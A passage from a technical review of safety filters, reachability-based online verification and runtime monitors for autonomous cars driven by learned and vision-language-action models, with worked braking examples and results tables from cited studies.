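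The method also needs at least $1/\eta-1$ calibration drives to guarantee a failure probability of at most $\eta$. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of drives, so $\hat q$ is infinite. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million takes at least 999,999 drives.

Finally, the recorded road users reacted to the car that made the recording, not to the path the software selected. Chang and Ahmed also let their predicted margin override the planner in 50 closed-loop simulations. The collision score didn't change, and the overall score fell slightly, from 0.944 to 0.940. They don't claim a guarantee for this use. A guarantee would require calibrating on complete drives with the override active.

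### Caution that depends on the model's confidence

The limit on how fast the margin may shrink is usually fixed. A strict limit slows the car everywhere, and needless braking can itself be dangerous, but a loose limit leaves little room when an assumption fails. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, vary the limit according to how familiar the situation is to the driving network.

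The idea was tested in a simulation of one-tenth-scale race cars. A small network steers from laser scans, and another network compresses and reconstructs each scan. The filter limits how much the car's safety margin can shrink at each step. This margin is the clearance the car would keep if it braked to a stop while steering straight, fully left or fully right, whichever leaves the most room. A poor reconstruction suggests that the scan is unlike the training data, so the filter lowers the limit to as little as 8% per step. When the scan looks familiar, the filter allows up to 55%.

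The filter's equations assume a friction coefficient of 1.05. Each method drove 60 laps at that value and 60 more at 0.6, with no change to the equations:

| Filter | Crashes, friction as assumed | Crashes, low friction | Average lap, low friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | – |
| Always strict (8%) | 0 | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (55%) | 0 | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Depends on confidence | 0 | 0 | 30.8 s |

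As long as the assumption held, every filter prevented every crash, as the theory predicts. On the slippery track the guarantee no longer applied, and the permissive filter crashed in a sixth of its laps. Neither the adaptive filter nor the strict one crashed, so the adaptive filter's only advantage over the strict one was that it was half a second faster per lap.

The filter worked partly by luck. Laser scans don't show friction, but they looked unfamiliar at sharp corners because the training tracks had none, and sharp corners are also where low friction matters most. On a familiar straight road covered in ice, the same filter would stay permissive. Borquez and Fisac list this coincidence as a condition of their method and call the results preliminary. For a VLA model, a good measure of confidence is also hard to find, since a fluent explanation of the scene can be wrong.

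### Filters on learned image features

All the filters above need a distance or a position at some point. To avoid this, some researchers build the filter on features, the list of numbers that a pretrained vision network computes from an image. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared five such networks. On top of each one they trained a value function

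$$V(s)=\min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\},$$

which is the smallest margin that will occur from state $s$ onwards if the robot always takes the best action. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The filter lets the robot's own controller act while the value stays high enough, and otherwise switches to the action with the highest value. An exact $V$ would give a guarantee, but here $V$ is itself the output of a trained network, and nobody has bounded its error.

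In one test, a simulated car had to reach a goal in an area with hazards. Without a filter, it always arrived but spent an average of 61 time steps per run in a hazard. Training the vision networks further with the filter reduced the average to between 19 and 49, but the car then reached its goal in only 20% to 32% of runs. With one of the networks left unchanged, the filter increased the average to 73. A network that was good at recognising failures in images was not necessarily a good basis for a filter. The only test with realistic road traffic, in CARLA, covered that recognition task, so it doesn't show how such a filter would affect driving.

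*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network to imitate a barrier function that has access to exact positions, using only camera images as the network's input. The resulting filter reduced collisions in simulation and on a real robot. But the barrier function's safety proof doesn't apply to the network, and the paper leaves unfamiliar environments to future work.

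*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) partly addresses this problem by making the filter stricter or more permissive according to its recent prediction errors. The method therefore doesn't require drives to come from a fixed distribution. It suits frequent, small errors, such as a distance estimate that drifts as the light fades. It can't help when the network misses a pedestrian once, because the filter adjusts only after the error.

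## Online verification: checking each plan before it is driven

Online verification checks a whole planned trajectory before the car drives it, whereas a barrier filter usually limits one command at a time. Software checks the plan against everything that other road users could lawfully do over the next few seconds, and only plans that pass reach the tracking controller. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested the idea on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed it further with funding from BMW, and Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published the main study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) sets out the method with its proof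 and test data.

### Where other road users could be

A vehicle's reachable set contains every state it could be in at time $t$:

$$R(t)=\{\,x(t)\;:\;x(0)\in X_0,\ \ u(\tau)\in U\ \text{for}\ 0\le\tau\le t\,\}.$$

Here $X_0$ contains the states the vehicle may be in now, allowing for measurement errors, and $U$ contains the accelerations it can produce. The set covers every choice the driver could make, so the software doesn't have to predict what the driver intends.

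Exact reachable sets take too long to compute. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* explains that the researchers instead use simplified models that can move more freely than real road users. The resulting set is larger than the exact one, but it includes every position the real vehicle could reach, so the error is on the safe side.

Suppose a car in a town is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared, and stays below 16.7 metres per second (20% over a limit of 50 kilometres per hour). It will have moved between 6 and 14 metres after one second, and between 6 and 47 metres after three.

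Allowing for hostile drivers as well would make planning impossible. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) notes that if everyone in dense traffic might be trying to hit the ego vehicle, it would probably have a collision every few seconds. Pek therefore removes unlawful motions from the sets, using rules taken mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Under these rules, vehicles don't reverse in their lane, leave the road, move into an oncoming lane or exceed the speed limit by more than a chosen factor. Drivers behind the ego vehicle keep a safe distance, and pedestrians cross roughly at right angles. Unlike SafeAuto's formulas, which constrain the ego vehicle, these rules constrain the behavior it must expect from others. Pek uses the term legal safety for the resulting property that the ego vehicle never causes a collision, whatever lawful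 actions others take.

*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shrinks the reachable sets further without losing any lawful motion. If a car is behind a slow lorry where overtaking is forbidden, deleting the oncoming lane from the car's reachable set still leaves the road in front of the lorry, which the car could reach only by overtaking. Computing complete lawful motions removes that stretch too, which gives the ego vehicle more room to plan.

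### A plan with a way out

The sets grow so fast that few plans stay clear of them for their full length. The method requires only the beginning of a plan to be clear, as long as the car can still escape afterwards. In each planning cycle, the software takes four steps:

1. It computes the regions that others could lawfully occupy at each moment.
2. It finds the last point on the planned trajectory from which an escape is certain to exist.
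3. From there it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves without entering any of those regions and ends in a safe state.
4. It releases the first part of the plan together with the fail-safe trajectory, or releases neither.

A safe state is one from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still clear of a junction or following another car at a sufficient distance. If a trajectory doesn't have to end in a safe state, it might pass the check only because it ends before a collision. In one of Pek's simulations, two overtaking trajectories both stayed clear for 3.5 seconds. One ended at 10.3 metres per second, and the car could still stop behind the vehicle ahead. The other ended 2.7 metres further on at 11.1 metres per second, and a crash was then unavoidable.

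*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. Pek's software computes the fail-safe trajectory itself, so it suits a neural network that outputs only a plan.

The proof that the car always has a verified manoeuvre available is by induction. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place, where its fail-safe trajectory is to stay put. In any later cycle, assume it is driving a released plan with a fail-safe trajectory attached. If the next plan passes in time, the car switches to it, and that plan has its own fail-safe trajectory. Otherwise, the car continues with the old plan and then drives the old fail-safe trajectory, which is still valid because the software checked it against every lawful motion other road users could make in the meantime. In both cases the car begins the next cycle with a verified manoeuvre. It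 therefore never depends on finding a new solution, whereas a barrier filter can reach a state where no command satisfies its limits.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

Pek's tests with recorded city traffic used a planning cycle of 0.6 seconds, which also works for an invented example. The ego vehicle approaches a marked crossing at 10 metres per second. At time zero its front bumper is 30 metres from the crossing. A pedestrian is standing 1.5 metres from the car's path and may lawfully step out. The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. While it drives one 0.6-second piece of its route, the software checks the next piece:

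| Time of check | Plan | Stopping point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.6 s | Drive on until 1.2 s, then brake | 22 m | Released |
| 0.6–1.2 s | Drive on until 1.8 s, then brake | 28 m | Released |
| 1.2–1.8 s | Drive on until 2.4 s, then brake | 34 m | Rejected |

If the car drove on until 2.4 seconds before braking, it would stop on the crossing. Driving across without stopping isn't safe either, because a pedestrian could step in front of the car before it is clear. If the crossing is 3 metres wide and the car 5 metres long, the front bumper has to reach the 38-metre mark, which takes until 3.8 seconds. Pek assumes that pedestrians accelerate at up to 0.6 metres per second squared, so someone standing still at 1.2 seconds could be in the car's path by 3.4 seconds. The car therefore follows the last released plan, starts braking at 1.8 seconds and stops 2 metres short of the crossing.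 If the pedestrian walks away in the meantime, the software may be able to verify a new plan that lets the car drive on without stopping.

The last check must finish by 1.8 seconds, when the car must either continue or brake. If it doesn't, the car brakes as if the plan had been rejected, so a slow computer causes needless braking but doesn't make the car unsafe. In Pek's tests, a check took 177 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor: 29 for the prediction, 92 for finding where the car could drive, and 56 for choosing and optimising the fail-safe trajectory. This average fits easily into 600 milliseconds, but it excludes preparing the input data, and the slowest checks will have taken longer.

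### The tests in Munich

Pek recorded three difficult situations in and around Munich and had the software plan a virtual car's path through each. In the first, the car turned left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds, the software couldn't rule out that the car would have to wait for a cyclist in the path of an oncoming vehicle, so the fail-safe trajectory held it back. In the second, the car changed lanes in dense traffic, in front of a vehicle that could lawfully speed up. The fail-safe trajectory led back to the original lane, but the gap stayed large enough that the car never needed it. In the third, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road.

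In the left-turn and pedestrian scenarios, Pek compared three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. Even with that planner, the car turned left safely, though it braked at up to 6 metres per second squared and waited at the junction for just under two seconds. In the pedestrian scenario, the car averaged 6.36 metres per second with that planner, slightly faster than the 6.09 it averaged with a planner that took others into account. These results support the main claim that safety doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. But the tests covered only a few situations, and the other road users were recorded, so they couldn't react to the virtual car.

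The team also made 127 drives on a closed BMW test track with foam dummies and simulated road users. The car stayed safe in all of them, even with a planner that chose random speeds and weaved. The largest gap between the planned and actual position was 2.25 metres. In the crossing example, an error of that size would put the bumper on the crossing. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) suggests enlarging the obstacles to allow for such errors.

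### Learned planners and language models

Pek also applied the safety check to a small learned planner, which could keep its lane or change lanes to the left or right on a simulated motorway. Its reward depended only on speed. In ten runs of about eight minutes each, it never crashed with the check on and crashed in nine runs with the check off. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the planner had trained with the check on, so it never had to learn to avoid collisions.

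*SanDRA* (2025) extends the method to driving decisions made by a large language model. For a decision such as speeding up in the current lane, the software computes which states the ego vehicle could reach while carrying it out. It then removes states that could lead to a collision with the vehicle ahead or that break the safe-distance rule. If no states are left, no trajectory can carry out the decision safely. The software computes fail-safe solutions in parallel, as Pek's does. The check comes before a trajectory exists, so it doesn't require the language model to handle geometry well.

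Another approach is to verify the planner in advance instead of checking each plan. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) does this for simulated unicycles and quadcopters. In one test, a learned barrier filter kept 46.4% of 1,000 runs safe, while the paper's method certified the whole system. But larger networks made the bounds looser, even though they imitated the expert better. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed reachable set grew without limit, although the real trajectories did not. Checking each plan avoids this problem because the calculation doesn't depend on the network's size.

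### Why a trajectory is easier to check than a pedal command

The check needs a planned trajectory, which some VLA models already output. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, plans 6.4 seconds ahead. The timing also looks feasible. Alpamayo 2 Edge needs up to 190 milliseconds to produce a plan, and Pek's check adds 177 milliseconds, for a total of less than 0.4 seconds.

The plans would still need adapting, because Alpamayo's trajectory starts at the car's present position and the check requires one that starts where the car will be at the end of the cycle. The software would have to cut off the first 0.6 seconds and test whether the rest joins the trajectory the car is already following. This test would also keep the car on its verified plan if the model suddenly switched to the other side of a traffic island, because the two trajectories wouldn't join.

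If a model outputs only pedal and steering commands, the software has no plan to check. Pek had the same problem when testing the method with a human driver, and assumed that the driver would hold the current controls for six seconds. A developer could instead check only that the car would still have an escape maneuver after the next command. At 20 commands a second, each check would have to finish within 50 milliseconds. Prediction and planning would just fit at the 36 milliseconds they averaged in the test with the human driver, but not at the 177 milliseconds they took in the recorded city scenarios.

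Neither kind of model provides the check's other input, a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and types. Pek notes that developers can't extract such an environment model from an end-to-end system. A car with a VLA model would therefore need separate perception software and a map for the check, and the guarantee would depend on both.

### When the assumptions fail

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. Pek describes the method as "garbage in, safety out", which is fair for noisy measurements because they only make the sets larger. The description doesn't hold if the cameras miss a pedestrian, because the method then computes no set for that pedestrian.

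The software assumes that other road users behave lawfully, but when someone breaks a rule, it stops relying on that rule for that person. It computed the stored fail-safe trajectory while still relying on the rule, so the induction no longer protects the car until a new plan passes. In the scenario with the phone, before the pedestrian stepped into the road, the researchers had already dropped the rule against doing so. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to drop a rule, but safety would then depend on the module doing so in time.

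Pek and Althoff reply that if a collision happens, they can show that another road user broke the law. As with RSS, this only establishes who is to blame. They also criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, an assumption that may not hold in practice. Legal safety has much the same weakness because it relies on others obeying the law.

Even lawful behaviour can exceed the assumed limits. An acceleration limit of 0.6 metres per second squared is low for a pedestrian in a hurry. At 2 metres per second squared, the pedestrian covers the 1.5 metres to the car's path in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.2, so a car that the software had cleared to cross within two seconds could hit them.

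Like RSS, the method needs the right value for the road's grip. Pek's settings for the recorded city scenarios allow the car to brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the crossing example, the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If a wet road allowed only 3.9, the car would stop 80 centimetres into the crossing.

Finally, the proof covers only the mathematical method, and Pek acknowledges that programming errors could still make the prototype unsafe. The prototype has only a few thousand lines of code, so verifying it is a far smaller task than verifying a network with billions of parameters. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), Rizaldi and colleagues have built traffic-rule checkers with code proven correct, but simpler monitors are standard in practice.

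### Is the car too cautious?

Pek and Althoff argue that preparing for everything others might lawfully do need not make a car block traffic, because the car keeps the fail-safe trajectory in reserve and rarely has to drive it. To measure how often it would, they recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon commuter traffic, then used their software to check the driver's control inputs. On the drive with the most rejections, the software rejected 101 of 6,157 inputs, or 1.64%.

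Of these, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead or the measurements were too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 cases the software lacked right-of-way rules and predicted that others would turn across the car's path. In 14 the optimisation program failed, and in 7 a vehicle had driven off the map into a parking area, so the software treated that vehicle as able to go anywhere.

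The percentage is low, but 101 rejections in 21 minutes is an average of almost five a minute, many of them in clusters. The longest false alarm would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 metres per second in 1.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff think that passengers wouldn't immediately notice. That seems optimistic, since the average braking would be 2.7 metres per second squared and the driver behind would have to react too. The check ignores following traffic in the car's own lane because the law requires those drivers to keep their distance. A false alarm could therefore lead to a rear-end crash even though the car remained legally safe. The car's own driver also kept driving through every rejection, so the recordings can't show how a car that obeyed the software would have behaved.

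In a driving simulator, 31 people compared cruise control with and without the check. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. But the version without the check ignored vehicles cutting in, while the checked version received information about them, so the check may explain only part of the improvement.

More complete traffic rules would remove some of the false alarms. In the crossing example, suppose the pedestrian is waiting for a friend. Accelerating from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.2 seconds to clear the crossing, but the pedestrian could be in its path after 2.2 seconds, so the car would wait as long as the pedestrian did. A rule that pedestrians don't walk into a car already on the crossing would let the car proceed.

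Developers can also learn smaller sets from data. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes learning reachable sets while driving, to make backup plans less cautious. However, a learned set may leave out rare but lawful behaviour. Suppose a trajectory predictor, with an allowance for its past errors, predicts that the car from the earlier example will travel between 27 and 33 metres in three seconds. This set is only 6 metres long, compared with 41 for the lawful one. But if the car brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 6 metres, well short of the 27-metre minimum. *SanDRA* uses predicted trajectories to represent how others will probably interact with the ego vehicle, but bases its safety guarantee on the larger lawful sets.

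## Runtime monitors tested on driving VLAs in simulation

A runtime monitor checks a model's output while the car is driving and can reject it or hand over control. Many such systems follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a high-performing but unverified main controller, a simple, trusted fallback, and a rule for switching between them. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite the Boeing 777's flight controller as an example in *Causal Scene Narration with Runtime Safety Supervision for Vision-Language-Action Driving* (2026), and they built a version of Simplex for the driving VLA LMDrive.

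Simplex is attractive because a proof has to cover only the fallback and the switching rule. If the switch always happens while the fallback can still keep the car within its constraints, the car stays within them however badly the main controller behaves. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second, and the main controller is still accelerating in the half second before the fallback's brakes take hold. As in the RSS following example, the car could cover 10.4 metres in that time and reach 21.5 metres per second. A fallback that brakes at 6 metres per second squared would need another 38.5 metres to stop it, so the switch has to happen at least 49 metres from the lorry.

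Barrier filters and verified escape manoeuvres derive the switching point from equations like these. The monitors in this section mostly use thresholds that developers picked by hand, so the evidence that they work comes from tests.

### Two monitors for LMDrive

Li and colleagues tested LMDrive on 16 routes in eight CARLA towns and repeated every route five times. Twelve of the routes were at night, in rain or in fog. The version in the table below had extra training on ranked examples of good and bad driving, which did not change its average score.

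The driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a multiplier, which starts at 1 and drops with each collision or traffic violation. A car that completes 60% of a route with a multiplier of 0.7 scores 42.

| Version of LMDrive | Driving score | Route completed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 32.49 ± 3.34 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| Time-to-collision monitor | 22.02 ± 4.07 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
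| Wrong-turn and stall monitor | 33.17 ± 1.42 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| Better text input, no monitor | 40.45 ± 3.79 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| Better text input, wrong-turn and stall monitor | 35.74 ± 1.37 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, which show how much the average varies when five results are repeatedly drawn at random from the five repetitions, allowing duplicates. They therefore reflect variation between repetitions but not from the choice of routes, which can be much larger. When Li and colleagues compared two text formats route by route, the average difference was 4 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 13.4.

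The time-to-collision monitor divides the gap to an obstacle by the closing speed and brakes hard if the result is below 2 seconds. It made the driving much worse. The car braked unnecessarily, stopped, started again, and often got stuck until the simulator abandoned the run. Even the multiplier got worse, although the car covered less distance and so had fewer chances to break a rule.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the car is braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, to stop 2 metres behind a queue. When it has slowed to 6.8 metres per second, it is 13.7 metres from the queue, or 2 seconds away at that speed, so this ordinary stop triggers the monitor. If the monitor then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops almost 10 metres short of the queue and has to set off again. On a motorway, the same threshold triggers braking too late, because a car travelling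 at 30 metres per second has only 60 metres left and needs 75 to stop at that braking rate.

The other monitor doesn't measure distances at all. It has two rules:

- If the route calls for a turn and the car hasn't yet entered the junction, the last predicted waypoint must lie at least 20 degrees to the correct side.
- If the throttle is above 0.2, the car must exceed 0.1 metres per second within about a second and a half.

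Neither of the monitor's rules triggered in 96 logged route runs. The cars completed only about half of each route on average and committed many violations, so the monitor's rules did not cover the failures that occurred. The small apparent improvement with the monitor in the table (from 32.49 to 33.17) is well within the noise.

#### How a monitor that never fired lowered the score

The better text input links the instruction to the scene, using facts taken directly from the simulator. LMDrive normally receives "Turn left" and a separate warning about pedestrians. With the new input, it receives an instruction to turn left but first yield to the pedestrian crossing from the right, 5 metres away. This raised the score to 40.45, but adding the wrong-turn and stall monitor lowered it to 35.74.

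The two intervals overlap slightly, but a separate set of three repetitions found an even bigger drop, from 43.8 to 36.0, so the effect is probably real. Since the rules never fired, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a side effect of the monitor's software, which limits steering to 0.8 and throttle to 0.9 of their full range at every step, even when no rule fires. The limit rarely matters with the original text because the model steers gently, but better warnings make the model swerve earlier and harder, and the limit then reduces the swerve. If full steering would move the car 2 metres around an obstacle, 80% steering moves it only about 1.6 metres over the same distance.

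This explanation fits the logs, but the direct test would be to remove the limits and drive the routes again. Li and colleagues propose this test but don't report it. Either way, a fixed limit on commands can be harmful, because whether a steering angle is safe depends on where the obstacle is, and the software applied the limit without checking that.

#### The fallback had information that a real car lacks

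Neither rule fired, so the tests never exercised the fallback, which would have handed control for at least a second to CARLA's Traffic Manager. This rule-based driver has a detailed map and the exact position of every road user. A real car has neither exact positions nor a guaranteed correct map, so success with this fallback would be weak evidence that one relying on cameras would work.

Nobody has shown that this fallback is safe in the states where it would take over, either. Li and colleagues set it to follow other cars at a distance of 5 metres, but RSS requires 6.6 metres at just 5 metres per second, given the braking and reaction values from the earlier car-following example.

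The first version of the paper claimed a conditional safety guarantee: if the monitor classifies the situation correctly, the car doesn't carry out an action that breaks the two rules. The revised version calls the monitor a heuristic, which is more accurate because the 20-degree threshold comes from typical CARLA junctions, and a path can bend 20 degrees to the left and still go through a pedestrian. The revision also withdraws the conclusion that monitoring the model's intentions was better than monitoring distances, since the wrong-turn monitor beat the time-to-collision monitor mainly by not intervening.

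### Does the path match the explanation?

Some VLA models output a description of the planned manoeuvre along with the path, so a monitor can also check whether the path carries out that manoeuvre. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether software can detect paths that don't, using 150 explanations and paths collected from Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator.

An explanation is useful for this only if it is right. Human annotators judged 50 of the 150 explanations unreliable. In 43 of those cases, the explanation relied on something the images didn't support, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Explanations for lane keeping were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but explanations for lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Yu and colleagues dropped the unreliable explanations and tested their monitors on the other 100. A car on the road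 would need another monitor to detect unreliable explanations, which they didn't build.

In 26 of the 100 remaining pairs, the path didn't match the explanation. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and seven of those were among the 26 mismatches. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but even a perfect mismatch detector would miss two of the nine unsafe paths and flag 19 safe ones.

A path can seem to contradict the model's explanation when it is measured against the car's initial heading instead of the lane. In one example, the model's stated plan is to move left around a bin, but the path ends 6.6 metres to the right of the initial heading. The road bends right, and relative to the lane the car does move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Yu and colleagues' best monitor therefore gives the path's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map,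 to a language model, which scores consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises the alarm.

| Monitor | Mismatches flagged (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of phrases | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | – |
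| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, path and lane | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14, path and lane | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Two-second following rule | – | – | 4 | 33 | – |

The lane information helps. With it, every language model flagged all seven unsafe mismatches, but a monitor that misses one in ten such paths would still catch all seven almost half the time. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, these monitors each flagged between 7 and 10.

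The false alarms are a bigger problem. The best monitor flagged 18 of 91 safe paths, so only 7 of its 25 alarms were for unsafe paths. Unsafe paths made up 9% of this collection. They are far rarer in ordinary driving, where nearly every alarm would be false unless the monitor also flagged far fewer safe paths.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of making the alarm more selective. When only a score of 1 triggered an alarm, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, depending on the language model, but the monitor caught at most 42% of mismatches. For a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Yu and colleagues sensibly suggest a strict setting if an alarm triggers an emergency manoeuvre and a loose one if it marks a drive for later review.

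Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second in this set-up. Of the monitors with lane information, only the one using Jev, a model that picks an answer without writing any text, came close to that pace, and it also had the most false alarms. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels almost 40 metres. The monitors were tested on recorded pairs and no alarm acted on the car, so the study can't show whether the alarms would have prevented a crash.

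### AutoAgent0: driving only plans that pass a check

*AutoAgent0* (2026) does let its monitor change how the car drives. An ordinary driving network proposes several trajectories. A separate detector lists nearby objects, and a rule-based check scores each trajectory against that list. If none passes, a vision-language model picks a recovery manoeuvre from a library of 15, such as reversing or passing on the left. Software then generates versions of that manoeuvre and runs them through the same check. If none passes within a limited number of attempts, the car brakes.

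The driving networks in the tests, such as SparseDriveV2 and UniAD, aren't VLA models. But the check takes a trajectory as input, so it should work with a VLA that outputs one.

It calculates

$$\text{score}=N\cdot D\cdot P\cdot\frac{5T+5E+2L}{12}$$

and admits a trajectory that scores at least 0.43. $N$ is 0 if the software predicts a collision within a short horizon. $D$ depends on whether the trajectory ends in a lane, on the shoulder or off the road. $T$ is 0 if a further look up to a second ahead finds an overlap with another road user, and if that road user is a pedestrian, $P$ is 0 as well. $E$ measures progress and $L$ lane keeping.

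Each of the first three factors can veto a trajectory, but the rest are combined in a weighted average. A trajectory that fails $T$ because of another vehicle, makes full progress and ends near the centre of its lane scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. This resembles SafeAuto's soft rules, where other considerations could outweigh a red light. The lane and road checks cover only the end of the trajectory, so one that crosses a pavement before then could pass. The collision checks use a single forecast for each road user instead of everything that person might lawfully do. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that passing doesn't establish continuous collision avoidance.

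As a way of driving better, it works well. The main test, Fail2Drive, has 200 routes in CARLA, half of them with unusual hazards such as animals on the road. Adding the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2 gave:

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the check, braking if nothing passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
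| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with exact object data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone removed almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because a car that only brakes gets stuck behind a roadblock. Recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone. In the last row, which is the most relevant to a guarantee, the simulator supplied the exact position of every object and there was still about one collision for every nine routes, so faulty perception can't be the only cause.

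In a test on 34 routes, making the check stricter eliminated collisions, but the car ran out of time more often. At a threshold of 0.43, there were two collisions, and the car ran out of time on two routes. At 0.84, where any single failed term means rejection, there were no collisions, but the car ran out of time on 12 routes.

*AutoAgent0* also compares its system with simpler monitors on 160 of the routes. SparseDriveV2 completed 63.8% of them by itself, 55.6% with an RSS monitor, and 46.3% with a monitor that slows the car when the network seems uncertain. The full system completed 83.8%. The RSS figure shouldn't count against RSS itself, because the RSS proof assumes that the car responds as RSS requires, and this set-up didn't ensure that. Braking replaced the network's plan only if it passed the check and also scored higher. In one scene with animals crossing, RSS required braking,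 but the original plan scored higher, so the car drove on and hit something.

#### Pausing the world to think

The vision-language model typically took about 4 seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre, and the simulator was paused during that time. A real car moving at 10 metres per second would have travelled about 40 metres. *AutoAgent0* states that its results don't demonstrate protection during such a delay, and that a real car would need an independent low-level safety controller for that time.

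The last resort has a similar gap. When no candidate plan passes the check, the car brakes, and the braking doesn't have to pass the check. *AutoAgent0* notes that braking therefore lacks the assurance of an admitted plan. It is usually the best option left, but it may not be safe if every candidate failed because the car is already too close to stop or is standing across a junction. In Pek's method, by contrast, the software verifies the emergency manoeuvre before the car starts on the plan that might need it.

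### From a useful monitor to a guarantee

A monitor has to catch every violation of the specification, but it can only catch those that someone has defined. Tsai and Hariri (2026) illustrate this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. In a simple highway simulator, they corrupted high-level commands so that, for example, the car skipped a required checkpoint or entered a closed area. Monitors that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults. One that also predicted whether the car could still complete its task raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. Similarly, a VLA that is told to turn left but safely drives straight on would pass every distance check.

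The alarm must also come early enough to act on. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time spent diagnosing a failure may itself cause the collision. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often an alarm could help a robot arm controlled by a VLA model. They saved the simulation state every few steps and restarted it many times from each saved state, sometimes letting the model continue and sometimes running a short scripted recovery first. Of 66 failed runs, 34 contained a saved state from which at least one of these options had roughly even or better odds of success. In the other 32, even a flawless alarm would have made little difference, because neither option was likely to succeed.

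In driving, too, the fallback can fail after the monitor activates it. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, 30 runs still failed with the better monitor, and the fallback had taken over in every one. These failures happened most often in dense traffic. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, which is roughly what many people mean when they say a car can always hand over to something simple. A guarantee would require proof that the fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor might activate it, including with worn brakes, a lorry close behind and the same faulty cameras that may have misled the VLA.

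A car that never moves has no missed violations or late alarms, so false alarms have to be considered separately. Too many of them would make the system unusable, and they can also make it less safe if the driver behind doesn't expect the braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests a Simplex design for a learned driver in scenes without traffic, using injected faults. Leaving out traffic makes it easier to tell whether the safety layer catches the faults, but the test can't reveal the kind of needless braking in traffic that ruined LMDrive's score.

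How many false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a robot that stops and starts again after each alarm. Even an ideal detector, which recognised every failure immediately, could afford to interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs before the wasted restarts outweighed the time saved. A similar sum for a car would be

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot d\cdot\frac{B}{C},$$

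where $p$ is the share of plans that would cause a crash, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches in time, $B$ the benefit of preventing a crash and $C$ the cost of a needless intervention. The monitor does more good than harm if it flags less than a fraction $f^*$ of the safe plans.

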